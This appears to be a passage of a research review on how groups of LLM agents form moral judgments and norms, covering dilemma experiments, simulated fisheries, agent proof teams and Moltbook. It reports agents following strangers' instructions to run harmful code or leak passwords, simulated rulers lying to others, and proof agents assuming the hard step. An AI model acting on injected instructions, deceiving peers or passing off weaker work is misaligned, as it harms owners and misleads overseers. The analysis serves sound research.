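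Most models' scores for instrumental harm changed a lot when the statements were inverted, and some crossed neutral. Llama's scores for harm stayed nearly constant, but its scores for beneficence changed a lot. Groups were about as unstable as single agents. Erisken and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models react most strongly to the first harm they read. The original statement opens with the pain of the experiment and the inverted one with the suffering of millions, so a model that reacts against whichever harm comes first would score 2 on the original and 6 on the inverted version.

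Some of the instability may come from the inversions. In another original statement, sharing food equally with a stranger in a survival scenario is a duty, and in the inverted version, putting one's own supply first is a duty. Someone who thinks neither is a duty can consistently disagree with both.

Models' answers to the trolley cases also depend on wording. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four models from 2024 and 2025 about the switch and the footbridge in several ways. "Named" prompts named the dilemma and asked "Should I?", "described" prompts spelled out the scenario, and "permissible" prompts asked whether the act is morally permissible. The table shows how often each model endorsed sacrificing one person to save five.

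| Model | Switch: named | Switch: described | Switch: permissible | Footbridge: named | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 14% of the time, a figure that mostly reflects refusals and evasive answers. Nine days earlier, the same version had endorsed it 30% of the time with the same prompt. GPT-4o mini answered "yes" to the switch question even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

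Unstable answers alone would not make groups rate dilemmas differently from single agents, because both rated the same dilemmas. The prompts in the experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues differed slightly in wording between the two conditions, but the same difference applied to impersonal dilemmas, where ratings did not move. The boost is therefore probably a real effect of the group procedure on these ratings, though it does not show that a model moved from one stable moral view to another. Having groups also rate the refusal to push the man would help to explain the boost, because agents that had become more utilitarian should find refusing less acceptable, while agents that had become more lenient should find it more acceptable.

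### Peer pressure

The groups in *MAEBE* often moved towards the ends of the scale, and for most models, the answers given alone did not reliably predict the group's answers. If a model that rejects instrumental harm when alone gives a more extreme answer in a group, it rejects that harm more firmly, which is the opposite of the utilitarian boost. Both results can be right because the experiments used different models, questions and group sizes, but groups of agents do not always become more utilitarian.

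To find out why agents changed their answers, Erisken and colleagues had another language model classify the agents' one-sentence reasons. In groups whose agents all ran on the same model, the classifier attributed convergence to peer pressure in 62.8% of Claude's relevant responses, 42.7% of Llama's, 24.8% of GPT's, 10.1% of Qwen's, 4.3% of DeepSeek's and 0.2% of Gemini's. In another arrangement, agents communicated only through a supervisor that summarised the others' answers. There, the share attributed to peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9% when the supervisor was instructed to talk agents out of their first answers.

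"Peer pressure" may be too strong a term for some of these changes. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito et al. (2026) distinguish normative conformity, which is agreeing to avoid conflict or gain acceptance, from informational conformity, which is treating peers' opinions as evidence about the right answer. In *MAEBE*, the researchers chose a prompt that brought most groups to a single answer, and it invited agents to adopt another agent's answer if its rationale was stronger. Private final ratings, such as those Keshmirian and colleagues collected, should reduce normative conformity in people, but they are a weaker safeguard with LLM agents, whose prompts still contain the whole discussion.

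### Five models on the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Van Duijn and colleagues note that larger models mostly share people's average preferences but exaggerate them, choosing almost deterministically. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues tested whether discussion would bring models closer to people. Their groups combined Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and a DeepSeek chat model. The five models voted privately on each of 1,000 dilemmas, then debated for up to five rounds if they disagreed.

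The agents ended up unanimous on 947 dilemmas. Those that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of switching positions compared with other agents, after adjustment for the model, the type of dilemma and the length of the arguments.

Todorov and colleagues measured how much each of nine attributes, such as being human or being young, changed the probability of being spared. The models' figures differed from people's by an average of 0.209 in the pooled first votes and 0.315 in the groups' decisions, so discussion appeared to move the models away from human preferences. For example, the models' average preference for humans over animals started at 0.61, close to the human figure. After discussion, every model's preference was at least 0.95.

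Pooling the models' first votes makes the models look more like people than they were individually. Before discussion, Grok's preference for humans over animals was 1.00 and Llama's was 0.14. Their average is close to the human figure, although neither model was. When the researchers compared each model separately, only Qwen had moved much further from people, with its gap growing from 0.111 to 0.320. The other four models' gaps changed by less than 0.07, and two shrank slightly. A majority vote on the first answers would have been a fairer comparison, because a vote can also turn a moderate average into a nearly absolute rule.

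Discussion also raised the models' average preference for saving more lives from 0.71 to 0.90. This is a utilitarian shift, even though harm from a swerving car is impersonal and Keshmirian and colleagues found no such shift in impersonal dilemmas.

### Mixed groups and the order of speaking

Mixing models may reverse the utilitarian boost. On the poster, pairs running on the same model shifted towards utilitarian ratings (0.29 in log-odds), while pairs running on different models shifted away from them (−0.30). Pairs of different-sized models shifted strongly towards utilitarian ratings (1.40), which the poster does not explain.

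Keshmirian and colleagues also instructed some agents to reason as deontologists or utilitarians. Pairs of deontologists became more utilitarian during discussion, and mixed pairs became less utilitarian. The researchers see moral diversity as a promising remedy for the utilitarian boost. However, the same pattern could appear if agents drifted from their assigned roles back towards the model's usual view, since two deontologists would start out less utilitarian than that view and a mixed pair might start out more utilitarian.

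No one appears to have published a direct replication of the boost with the leading models of 2026. The closest later work is *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025; revised 2026), in which GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned blame in 1,000 disputes from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum. The study used the disputes on which human commenters disagreed most, and did not measure utilitarianism.

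A group's moral verdict can depend on an arbitrary choice of speaking order. When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 conformed the most of the three. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in agreement in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

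The discussion procedure can also determine whether a group agrees. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing different stakeholders reached full consensus in 6% of debates when they argued over a fixed list of actions, and in 95% when they voted yes or no on a single proposal that included the changes they had asked for. Liu, Song and colleagues found in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* that assigned persona traits such as age, class and ideology affected both the agents' first positions and the outcomes of debates on 131 relationship dilemmas.

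Results from pairs and triads may not extend to larger groups. Flint and colleagues found that the effects of interaction in the naming game change nonlinearly with group size.

### Whether the boost is an improvement

A utilitarian who thinks the man should be pushed will think the boost corrected the agents' first judgments, while a deontologist will think it corrupted them. The size of the shift, the number of agents that agree and their closeness to public opinion cannot settle who is right. Todorov and colleagues explicitly decline to say that their groups' decisions were morally worse. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the same point about training text, arguing that a principle can be common in human discourse without being just.

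Utilitarians and their critics can both object if a verdict changes with the order of speaking, or if agents raise their ratings by repeating each other without adding reasons. A rise in approval during discussion is also a practical concern for developers. If agents advising a hospital approved of poisoning a patient, their advice would conflict with the law and with doctors' professional duties, even if utilitarians accepted the argument for it.

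The label "utilitarian" may also imply too much. Himmelreich points out that people who accept sacrificing one person to save five sometimes do so from egocentric or antisocial attitudes rather than impartial concern for everyone. A "utilitarian" answer to the footbridge dilemma shows only that the respondent accepts a particular harm, which is one part of utilitarianism.

### What a rating cannot show about action

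Rating a dilemma has no consequences for the agent and harms nobody. The scenario also fixes the facts, so the agent knows that pushing the man will stop the trolley. An agent deployed to do a task would have to judge whether the danger was real, look for options that the questionnaire leaves out, and decide whether it had the authority to act. It could also act against its own moral judgment. In the games where moral framing conflicted with payoffs, models often took the profitable action even when the story made it plainly unethical.

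Researchers could test whether the utilitarian boost extends to actions by giving the same group a rating task and control of a simulated hospital, including an override that ends a patient's life. If discussion raised the group's ratings but the group never used the override, the boost would be a change only in what agents say about harm.

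## Simulated societies: rules that agents make and enforce

In most of the simulations below, agents propose rules for their own group, adopt some of them and bear the consequences, unlike agents that only rate a dilemma. This is closer to ethics than matching names is, because a rule about how much each member may take concerns what members ought to do, and it leaves some of them worse off. The designers still supply much of the setup, including the resource, the possible actions, the voting procedure and sometimes the agents' characters.

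### The first norm simulations

Axelrod's 1986 model gave each agent two traits. Boldness is an agent's readiness to break a rule when others might see it, and vengefulness is its readiness to punish an agent it sees breaking one. Punishing lowers the punisher's own score, so each agent does better by leaving it to the others, and the rule can collapse. Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a rule that agents also punish those who fail to punish.

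In 2024, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami built on this model with LLM agents assigned the same two traits. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the agents formed norms and metanorms through dialogue. But describing an agent as vengeful in its prompt already gives it much of the motive to punish, and Axelrod's paper is famous enough that an LLM could have learned its outcome from training text.

In 2024, Ren and colleagues introduced CRSEC, a framework that gives agents separate modules for creating and representing norms, spreading them, evaluating them and complying with them. It can show how norms spread among agents with these modules, but not whether agents would attend to norms without them.

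Other projects from that year differed in how much freedom they gave agents. In EvolutionaryAgent, the researchers set both the starting norms and how those norms should change, and agents that conformed more were more likely to reproduce. In Project Sid, up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft took up occupations without a script and followed collectively adopted rules such as taxation. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that training text probably contains many descriptions of such roles and behaviour.

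### Laws that nobody has to obey

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) asked agents to write laws for four cases in AI regulation, including a self-driving car's collision and a symphony composed by AI. The agents ran on ten open models released from 2023 to 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 2 and Qwen3. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points, and a tie earned each agent 5. The simulation did not apply the laws, so it did not test whether agents would obey them.

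Most of the arguments were based on justice or legality and few on overall welfare, even though discussion had made agents' ratings more utilitarian in the dilemma experiments.

Hota and Jokinen measured trust by how often an agent voted for someone who had voted for it in the previous round. Agents did so 45% of the time in groups of five copies of one model, and 16% of the time in groups of ten different models. They attribute such differences to the mix of models, but the groups also differed in size. An agent voting at random would return a vote 20% of the time in the groups of five and 10% of the time in the groups of ten.

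Group size alone explains another of the paper's measures, the share of possible voting links that agents used. With one vote each, *n* agents can use at most *n* of the *n*(*n* − 1) links between them, a share of 1/(*n* − 1). That share is 0.25 for five agents and 0.11 for ten. The paper reports the same figures but interprets them as denser endorsement among copies of one model.

Alliances were about equally stable in the two kinds of group, with agents joining or leaving the winning bloc between rounds 36% of the time in the same-model groups and 39% in the mixed ones. "Trust" may also be too strong a word for these votes, since an agent might back another's law to return a favour or because it prefers that law. Hota and Jokinen did not check whether the proposals differed in substance, so five copies of a model may have been choosing among five wordings of the same law.

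### Norms in words, enforced by peers

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), presents a fishing simulation in which rules have consequences. They wanted a simpler setting than CRSEC's because they thought the detail in CRSEC made it hard to tell what produced the norms. Ten agents share a lake and must eat a fixed amount each round. Unlike the agents in GovSim, they are not told how fishing affects the lake and have to work it out from what happens.

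Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the remaining stock. If *R* fish remain after the harvest, the next round starts with

*R* + *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*),

where *K* is the most the lake can hold and *r* is the growth rate. With the paper's listed capacity of 300, growth peaks at a stock of 150. The lake then gains 45 fish per round in the rich environment (*r* = 0.6) and 15 in the harsh one (*r* = 0.2).

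After fishing, each agent sees the others' efforts and payoffs and may punish one other agent by reducing its payoff. Each agent then revises its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community, and the group votes. The program copies the winning policy into everyone's prompt for the next round. No software checks compliance, so the agents judge violations themselves.

The designers also supplied the agents' starting attitudes. An altruistic agent began with a sentence such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one with a sentence such as "Take as much as you can before others do". The agents came up with the policies themselves. In one example from the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 agents began by recommending full effort and had cut it to 0.6 by round 10. Under their policy in round 40, each villager was to contribute to a common pool according to ability,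 and by round 50 two struggling members had priority. Nobody had suggested this welfare system to the agents, but it could not take effect because the simulation had no way to move fish between them.

A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than groups on any of the other six models, all from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds, apparently because they fished too cautiously. Some altruistic groups on smaller models starved for the same reason. In the harsh environment, altruistic starting beliefs helped groups on the larger models, but groups on the smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting beliefs.

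Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the design for three of the models. Groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average when agents could neither vote on a policy nor see how others were doing, 17.6 when they could only see others, and 27.1 when they could only vote. The average over all versions was 21.0, which implies about 23 for the full design if each version counts equally. A shared policy seems to have helped more than imitation. Imitation may have spread the habits of agents that were doing well in the short term by overfishing.

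The evidence on punishment is much weaker. Gupta and colleagues showed that cooperation collapses without punishment, but only among simple agents that follow fixed rules. They never tested the language models without it. In their list of settings, agents also lose nothing by punishing. If that applied to the language models too, they had no reason to leave punishment to others, and metanorms address exactly that problem.

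### Laws that run as code

A policy written in words can call for something the simulation cannot do, as the common pool did. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) avoided this problem by having agents write laws as short Python programs. GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulation, adapts the fishery from GovSim. After fishing and talking, each of five agents may propose a law. The software tests each proposed law on a copy of the simulation and gives the voters a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs every round until the agents repeal it.

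The designers decided what a law could change: catch limits, penalties, agents' savings, a shared treasury and who belonged to the group. The agents wrote all the laws. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and starved if its savings could not cover a shortfall. Rehm ran eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B, five times each per setting, with and without the power to make laws.

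Under abundance, the lake can sustain a catch of 50 units per round and the group needs 35. Nobody starved in 75.0% of the runs with self-governance, compared with 52.5% of those without. This gain was significant on its own (*p* = 0.035) but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (*p* = 0.211). Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for much of it, with four successes in five runs with self-governance and none in five without, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three successes to one when self-governance was added.

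The advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity, when the lake's sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough to feed only four agents. Only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and none of those without laws did.

"Survival of the whole community" counts starvation but not removal by vote, so a run can succeed on this measure even if members are expelled. In the one successful run, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent proposed a law that expelled four of the five members, including itself. Three of those four voted for it, and only one agent remained at the lake.

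Under fatal scarcity, two changes each raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. When agents used extended reasoning, they made and passed more proposals to remove members, and all 11 successful groups had lost members. When the treasury started with 100 units, agents mostly passed laws to share them out, and moral disagreement about whom to expel largely disappeared. Ten of the 11 successful groups in this condition kept all five members.

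### Voting to remove a member

Agents without these advantages often proposed removals and then voted them down. Over all three levels of scarcity, 16.9% of their proposals would have removed someone immediately, and 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits. Many of the removal proposals were also harsher than necessary. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 removal proposals that named victims would have expelled at least two members, even though the lake could have fed four if it was still well stocked.

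To find out what influenced the votes, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and repeatedly put altered versions of it to a vote. When the list of effects named a member who would be removed at once, 8.3% of votes were in favour, compared with 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later round and so did not appear on the list. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had not simply missed it. Showing them the full code lowered approval in both cases, but approval remained higher when the removal was delayed.

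Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. A more charitable reading is that agents accept a general rule for emergencies but refuse to single anyone out, much as people often distinguish between a law and a measure against a named person. The evidence only partly supports this reading. An immediate removal that gave a number instead of a name still won just 15.0% of votes, so timing mattered more than naming. Self-interest also mattered, since naming the future victim of a delayed removal cut approval by 38.6 points when the victim was the voter and by 5.5 points when it was someone else.

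A single sentence in the prompt could have an even larger effect. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time with no added note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note about self-interest. They reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they saw. The ballot asked about ethical concerns, which may have prompted these reports. Because agents reported a concern nearly every time, those concerns cannot explain why their votes changed so much.

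### Leaders, bosses and kings

Groups can also give some members more power than others. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Each candidate writes an agenda, the other agents vote, and the winner's agenda goes into everyone's prompt, but each agent still decides its own catch. The designers assigned the candidates characters ranging from altruistic to competitive, and the competitive candidates often received no votes.

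Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and had 55.4% higher welfare, measured by total catch. Elections mainly protect a group from being stuck with a bad leader. In the main GPT-4o test, groups caught the most under a permanent cooperative leader (221 units), followed by elected leaders (179), no leader (118) and a permanent competitive leader (101).

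Some of the gain may come from the candidates' assigned values, because half the agents in an eight-member group that held elections were candidates, whereas every agent in a leaderless group was neutral. But GPT-4o groups with mostly self-interested candidates still caught 171 units, so the agendas and elections probably contributed too.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies unelected power. Four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to its original size. Taking $3 earns an agent $1, while leaving $3 in the pool earns each of the four agents $0.75. In the unequal versions, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. This agent is either a boss, who may take up to $30 like everyone else, or a king, who may take everything left. In a third version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it.

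Across eleven models from 2024 to 2026, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was on average 34.5% lower under a boss than in groups of equals, 72.7% lower under an honest king and 87.3% lower under a king who could lie. GPT-4o was an exception, as its pools always survived under an honest king. GPT-5's pools always survived under a boss but never under an honest king.

In a separate test, GPT-4o mini always picked a sustainable amount to take, yet its groups under a king collapsed within a round or two, so ignorance does not explain these failures. A ruler that takes nearly everything can ruin a group that reasons well. Piatti and colleagues had attributed most failures in GovSim to a different cause, poor reasoning about long-term effects.

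The designers supplied the hierarchy, and the other agents had no way to object, punish or change the rules. Power over only the rules seems less dangerous. When Rehm let one agent in the fishery enact laws without a vote, 15.0% of groups under fatal scarcity avoided starvation, compared with 2.5% under majority rule, though the difference was not significant.

### Why an agent follows a rule

An agent may follow a rule because it accepts the rule, because the rule is in its prompt, or because the software enforces it. In GovSim-SelfGovern, the software can confiscate any catch above the legal limit, so a group may fish less even if its members don't accept the law. In the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, the prompt contains the adopted policy and an instruction to take it into account, so agents that comply may only be following the researchers' instruction.

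Rehm's experiment shows that a rule can influence agents that had no part in making it. One added note said that removing a member requires a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. No agent had proposed this rule, but it cut approval for removing a peer by 28 points. A note that the removed agent would die cut approval by only 10 points.

Three changes to a simulation could distinguish between the explanations. The table shows whether agents would still keep to a catch limit after each change, taking each explanation in turn as the only true one.

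| Change | Software enforcement | Presence in the prompt | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off enforcement and tell the agents | no | yes | yes |
| Delete the rule from the prompts but keep the record of the debate | yes | no | yes |
| Impose the rule on a group that voted it down | yes | yes | no |

The second change is the hardest to interpret. An agent's only memory of the debate is what its prompt contains, so deleting all record of the debate would also delete anything the agent had accepted during it. The record should therefore keep the arguments for the limit but omit the limit itself.

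The experiment also needs control groups that run on the same model but never discuss a limit. If they fish as moderately as the groups that made a rule, the restraint was there before the rule.

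## Agents outside the laboratory: working teams and Moltbook

Researchers who observe deployed agents rarely have a control group. They cannot rerun a project without its managers, or delete one rule from every prompt, to see what changes. They work mostly from records such as code, messages and the times of posts. A company that runs its own team of agents at least knows what it told them, but on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, thousands of owners gave their agents instructions that outsiders cannot see.

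### Dozens of agents and a 15,000-page proof

In October 2026, Axiom Math announced that AI agents had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language, in this case Lean, that lets a computer check every step. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days, and the project produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

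Before the agents began, Axiom drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Agents then claimed tasks from a shared list. Some split theorems into parts or searched for existing results, while others wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed an unproved result could ask another agent to prove it. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, so the team may have had nearly as many people as agents.

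Early on, agents kept proving something slightly different from what the project needed. Suppose an agent must show that three meetings fit into Room A on Monday, but proves only that they fit if nobody else has booked the room. The reasoning is valid, and Lean would accept it, but the agent has assumed the difficult part. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that rested on unproved assumptions of this kind.

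A different problem appeared on 13 October. Dozens of agents were still writing code and were as willing to work as before, but the team completed only one milestone task all day. The remaining problems hid many smaller ones, and the agents could not easily tell how much of the important work was done. The people in charge at Axiom responded by splitting the problems into smaller tasks and requiring agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the result the project needed.

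People and agents also worked on the mathematics together. The agents found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 paper by John Walter, so one of the theorems in the classification needed a new argument. Axiom consulted two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the key idea came from a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976. The agents then constructed and formalized a new result that completed the argument. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that did not need this result.

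A reader could not reconstruct this division of labour from the finished code alone. Even with Axiom's account, it is hard to say how far the agents would have got without the plan, the October change of strategy or the two specialists, because nobody ran the project without them.

### A thousand agents and one lead

Anthropic has come closer to removing the human manager. In August 2026, dozens of agents produced its first complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with direction from a researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The remedy was Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could use it to find unproved pieces that were ready to work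 on, and each proof had its own file, so they did not overwrite one another's work.

For a second run, Anthropic removed the platform and the researcher's steering. A team of 1,000 agents running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 produced a complete proof in 28.7 hours. The team used a third as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

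One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The prompt told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work, and a program graded each proof they submitted. The lead also received 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going.

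Anthropic gave the second team 59 intermediate milestones to prove on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The second team also had a newer model and many more agents. Any of these advantages could explain part of the improvement, so the comparison does not show that agents organise themselves better without a specialised platform. The second team's success still shows that a team this large can finish a long project without hour-to-hour human direction if people first choose the goal, mark out the route and appoint a leader.

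Claiming a task in the database resembles a convention. A claim prevents duplicated work only if other agents look for it and leave the task alone, much as a booking for Room A works only if others respect the calendar. Anthropic gave the agents no guidance on organisation beyond the hierarchy, so they may have settled some details themselves. But Anthropic chose the database partly because Claude already knew how to use one, and a model trained on so much software work has probably seen many teams claim tasks this way.

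Both projects suited teamwork unusually well. No agent gained by letting another down, so the projects provide little evidence about whether agents would cooperate against their own interests. The agents could also use Lean to check whether a proof was valid, whereas no such checker exists for moral questions. Using Lean let them avoid the kind of discussion in which a majority can talk a correct minority out of its answer.

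The hierarchy may have mattered too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and responses, but struggle when they must treat one another as lasting peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Moltbook is much closer to the second situation.

### What agents did on Moltbook

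On Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, agents post, comment and vote in communities on different topics while people watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets people operate an agent from their own computers. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at regular intervals, and the agent can then visit Moltbook and decide whether to post. The owner can also tell the agent to post at any time, and what to say.

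*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang et al., 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days. Within days, the agents were producing forms of government and organised religions. Only 4.1% of connections between agents ran in both directions, and the researchers classed 88.8% of comments as shallow, although many news reports treated these developments as the birth of a society.

The reciprocity figure is low for a community but well above chance. If each agent had replied to 20 others at random, fewer than one connection in a thousand would have been mutual. So some agents replied to those who had replied to them, or met them repeatedly in the same communities. But most did not build the lasting relationships that sustain cooperation in repeated games.

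Announcing a government is also much easier than running one. In the simulated fisheries, software could apply a law the agents had passed, and a bad law could starve them. An agent on Moltbook could ignore a constitution without losing anything. The agents there may also have drawn their religions from training text, which contains many accounts of prophets, scriptures and converts.

Two other studies from 2026 looked for change over time, which is better evidence of a society than a striking post. *MoltNet* found that agents changed their behaviour strongly in response to the community's rewards, and that posts in each community grew more alike as agents quickly adopted the local style. However, agents seldom responded to one another's emotions or sustained a dialogue, and their posts often had little to do with the personas in their profiles.

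In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou tracked the content of posts on Moltbook, how much each agent's posts came to resemble those of the agents it interacted with, and whether any agent gained lasting influence. The average content of posts soon stabilised, but individual agents remained diverse and hardly adapted to one another. Influence was short-lived, and no stable leaders or shared points of reference emerged.

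One study reports that agents conform and the other that they barely influence one another, but they may be describing different things. An agent that opens a community sees a page of popular posts and can copy their format without learning anything from a particular agent. This would be in-context learning, and its effect might not last beyond the visit. A stable average is also weak evidence of mutual influence, because agents built on the same few models would write similar things on average even if they never read one another's posts.

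### Warnings about risky instructions

The best evidence of a social norm on Moltbook comes from replies to posts that told other agents to do something. Such posts can be dangerous, since an agent that follows a stranger's instructions may run harmful code or reveal its owner's passwords. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They used a list of words and phrases to class 18.4% of the posts as urging action. These posts were more likely than others to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour, and toxic replies were rare.

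The warnings look like enforcement of a norm. No designer had set up a vote on risky instructions or told the whole population to police them, and the agents directed their warnings at the posts most likely to need them. But the data contain only 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts, so at least 85% of the posts had no comment, and most risky instructions probably went unchallenged.

It is also uncertain whether the agents shared a norm in Bicchieri's sense, which would require them both to expect others to give warnings and to believe that others thought they should. Developers train models to be cautious about unsafe instructions, and a model trained this way might give the same warning without seeing any other agent's comments. Researchers could investigate this fairly simply by showing the same posts to three groups of agents: one that sees no other comments, one that sees others giving warnings,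 and one that sees others following the instructions. If the rate of warnings were the same in all three groups, the warnings would come from a habit that each agent already had.

A habit of warning others can protect a group even if it comes from training, because the next agent to read a dangerous post may also read the warning. Manik and Wang's data do not show whether it does. To find out, researchers would need to know which agents went on to follow the instructions, but agents do this on their owners' computers, where researchers can't see it.

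### Separating agents' posts from their owners'

All these studies count posts from agents' accounts, but a person may have asked for any of those posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used OpenClaw's heartbeat to estimate how often this happened. An agent that posts only when the heartbeat wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person who keeps prompting an agent will produce bursts and gaps.

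Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean:

CV = *σ*/*μ*.

Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.07 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.02. Another agent posts at intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 15.5 hours, perhaps because its owner was at the keyboard for one evening. Its mean is also 4 hours, but its CV is about 1.66. Li treated accounts with a CV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Posting at random times would give a CV of about 1, so accounts above 1 post more unevenly than chance alone would usually produce.

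Li then traced six of the most publicised episodes to the accounts that started them. These episodes included talk of consciousness, the founding of a religion and hostility to humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li attributes them mainly to people.

A 44-hour shutdown of the site provided a partial check. Moltbook reset the agents' access credentials, so agents with attentive owners should have been able to return sooner than those left to run unattended. The accounts that Li had classed as human-influenced did come back first. This supports the idea that irregular posting goes with an attentive owner, but it does not show that the owner wrote or suggested any particular post.

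The method also works poorly for agents that post selectively. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The CV of the intervals between its posts is then √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time has a CV of 0.71, and one that posts a tenth of the time has a CV of 0.95, although no person has intervened. The CV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. Li's autonomous group will therefore exclude many agents that act alone but often choose not to post. Random selectivity cannot push the CV above 1, so it is less likely to put such agents in the human-influenced group. An agent that replies whenever something interesting happens could still be placed there, since interesting events come in bursts.

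Conversely, regular timing can hide human influence. An owner might write "You are the prophet of a new religion" in an agent's standing instructions and never change them. The agent would then post at regular intervals, and the method would class it as autonomous, even though a person had supplied the idea. People can also run scripts that post on a schedule. Li found that four accounts had produced about a third of all comments, so site-wide averages are a poor guide to what a typical agent does.

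Timing is therefore much better evidence of when a person stepped in than of where an idea came from. Li's result is a strong reason not to cite the famous episodes as proof that agents invent religions or turn against people when left alone, though it doesn't settle whether they ever would. The objection is weaker for the more ordinary findings, because an owner who wanted attention would have had little reason to prompt a routine safety warning, but nobody can rule out human prompting without seeing the prompts.

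The same gap affects later and more serious incidents. In October 2026, after an episode involving OpenAI agents, Morris (2026) suggested in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that rogue agents may be forming tribes. Bariach (2026) argues in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that safety will depend on the world that agents share, so making each model well behaved is not enough. The working teams offer some support for Bariach's view, since a better way of tracking the project rescued one of them. To test Morris's suggestion, investigators would need the agents' instructions, memories and permissions as well as their messages, and would have to run similar agents separately to see whether they behaved the same way without a group.

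## Whether agents' ethics comes from the group or from training

Even an investigator who had every prompt and message from a group of agents would not know how much of its ethics came from the models' training. Someone who thinks that such groups can develop an ethics of their own could argue as follows:

1. Groups of agents reach verdicts and adopt rules that their members do not reach alone.
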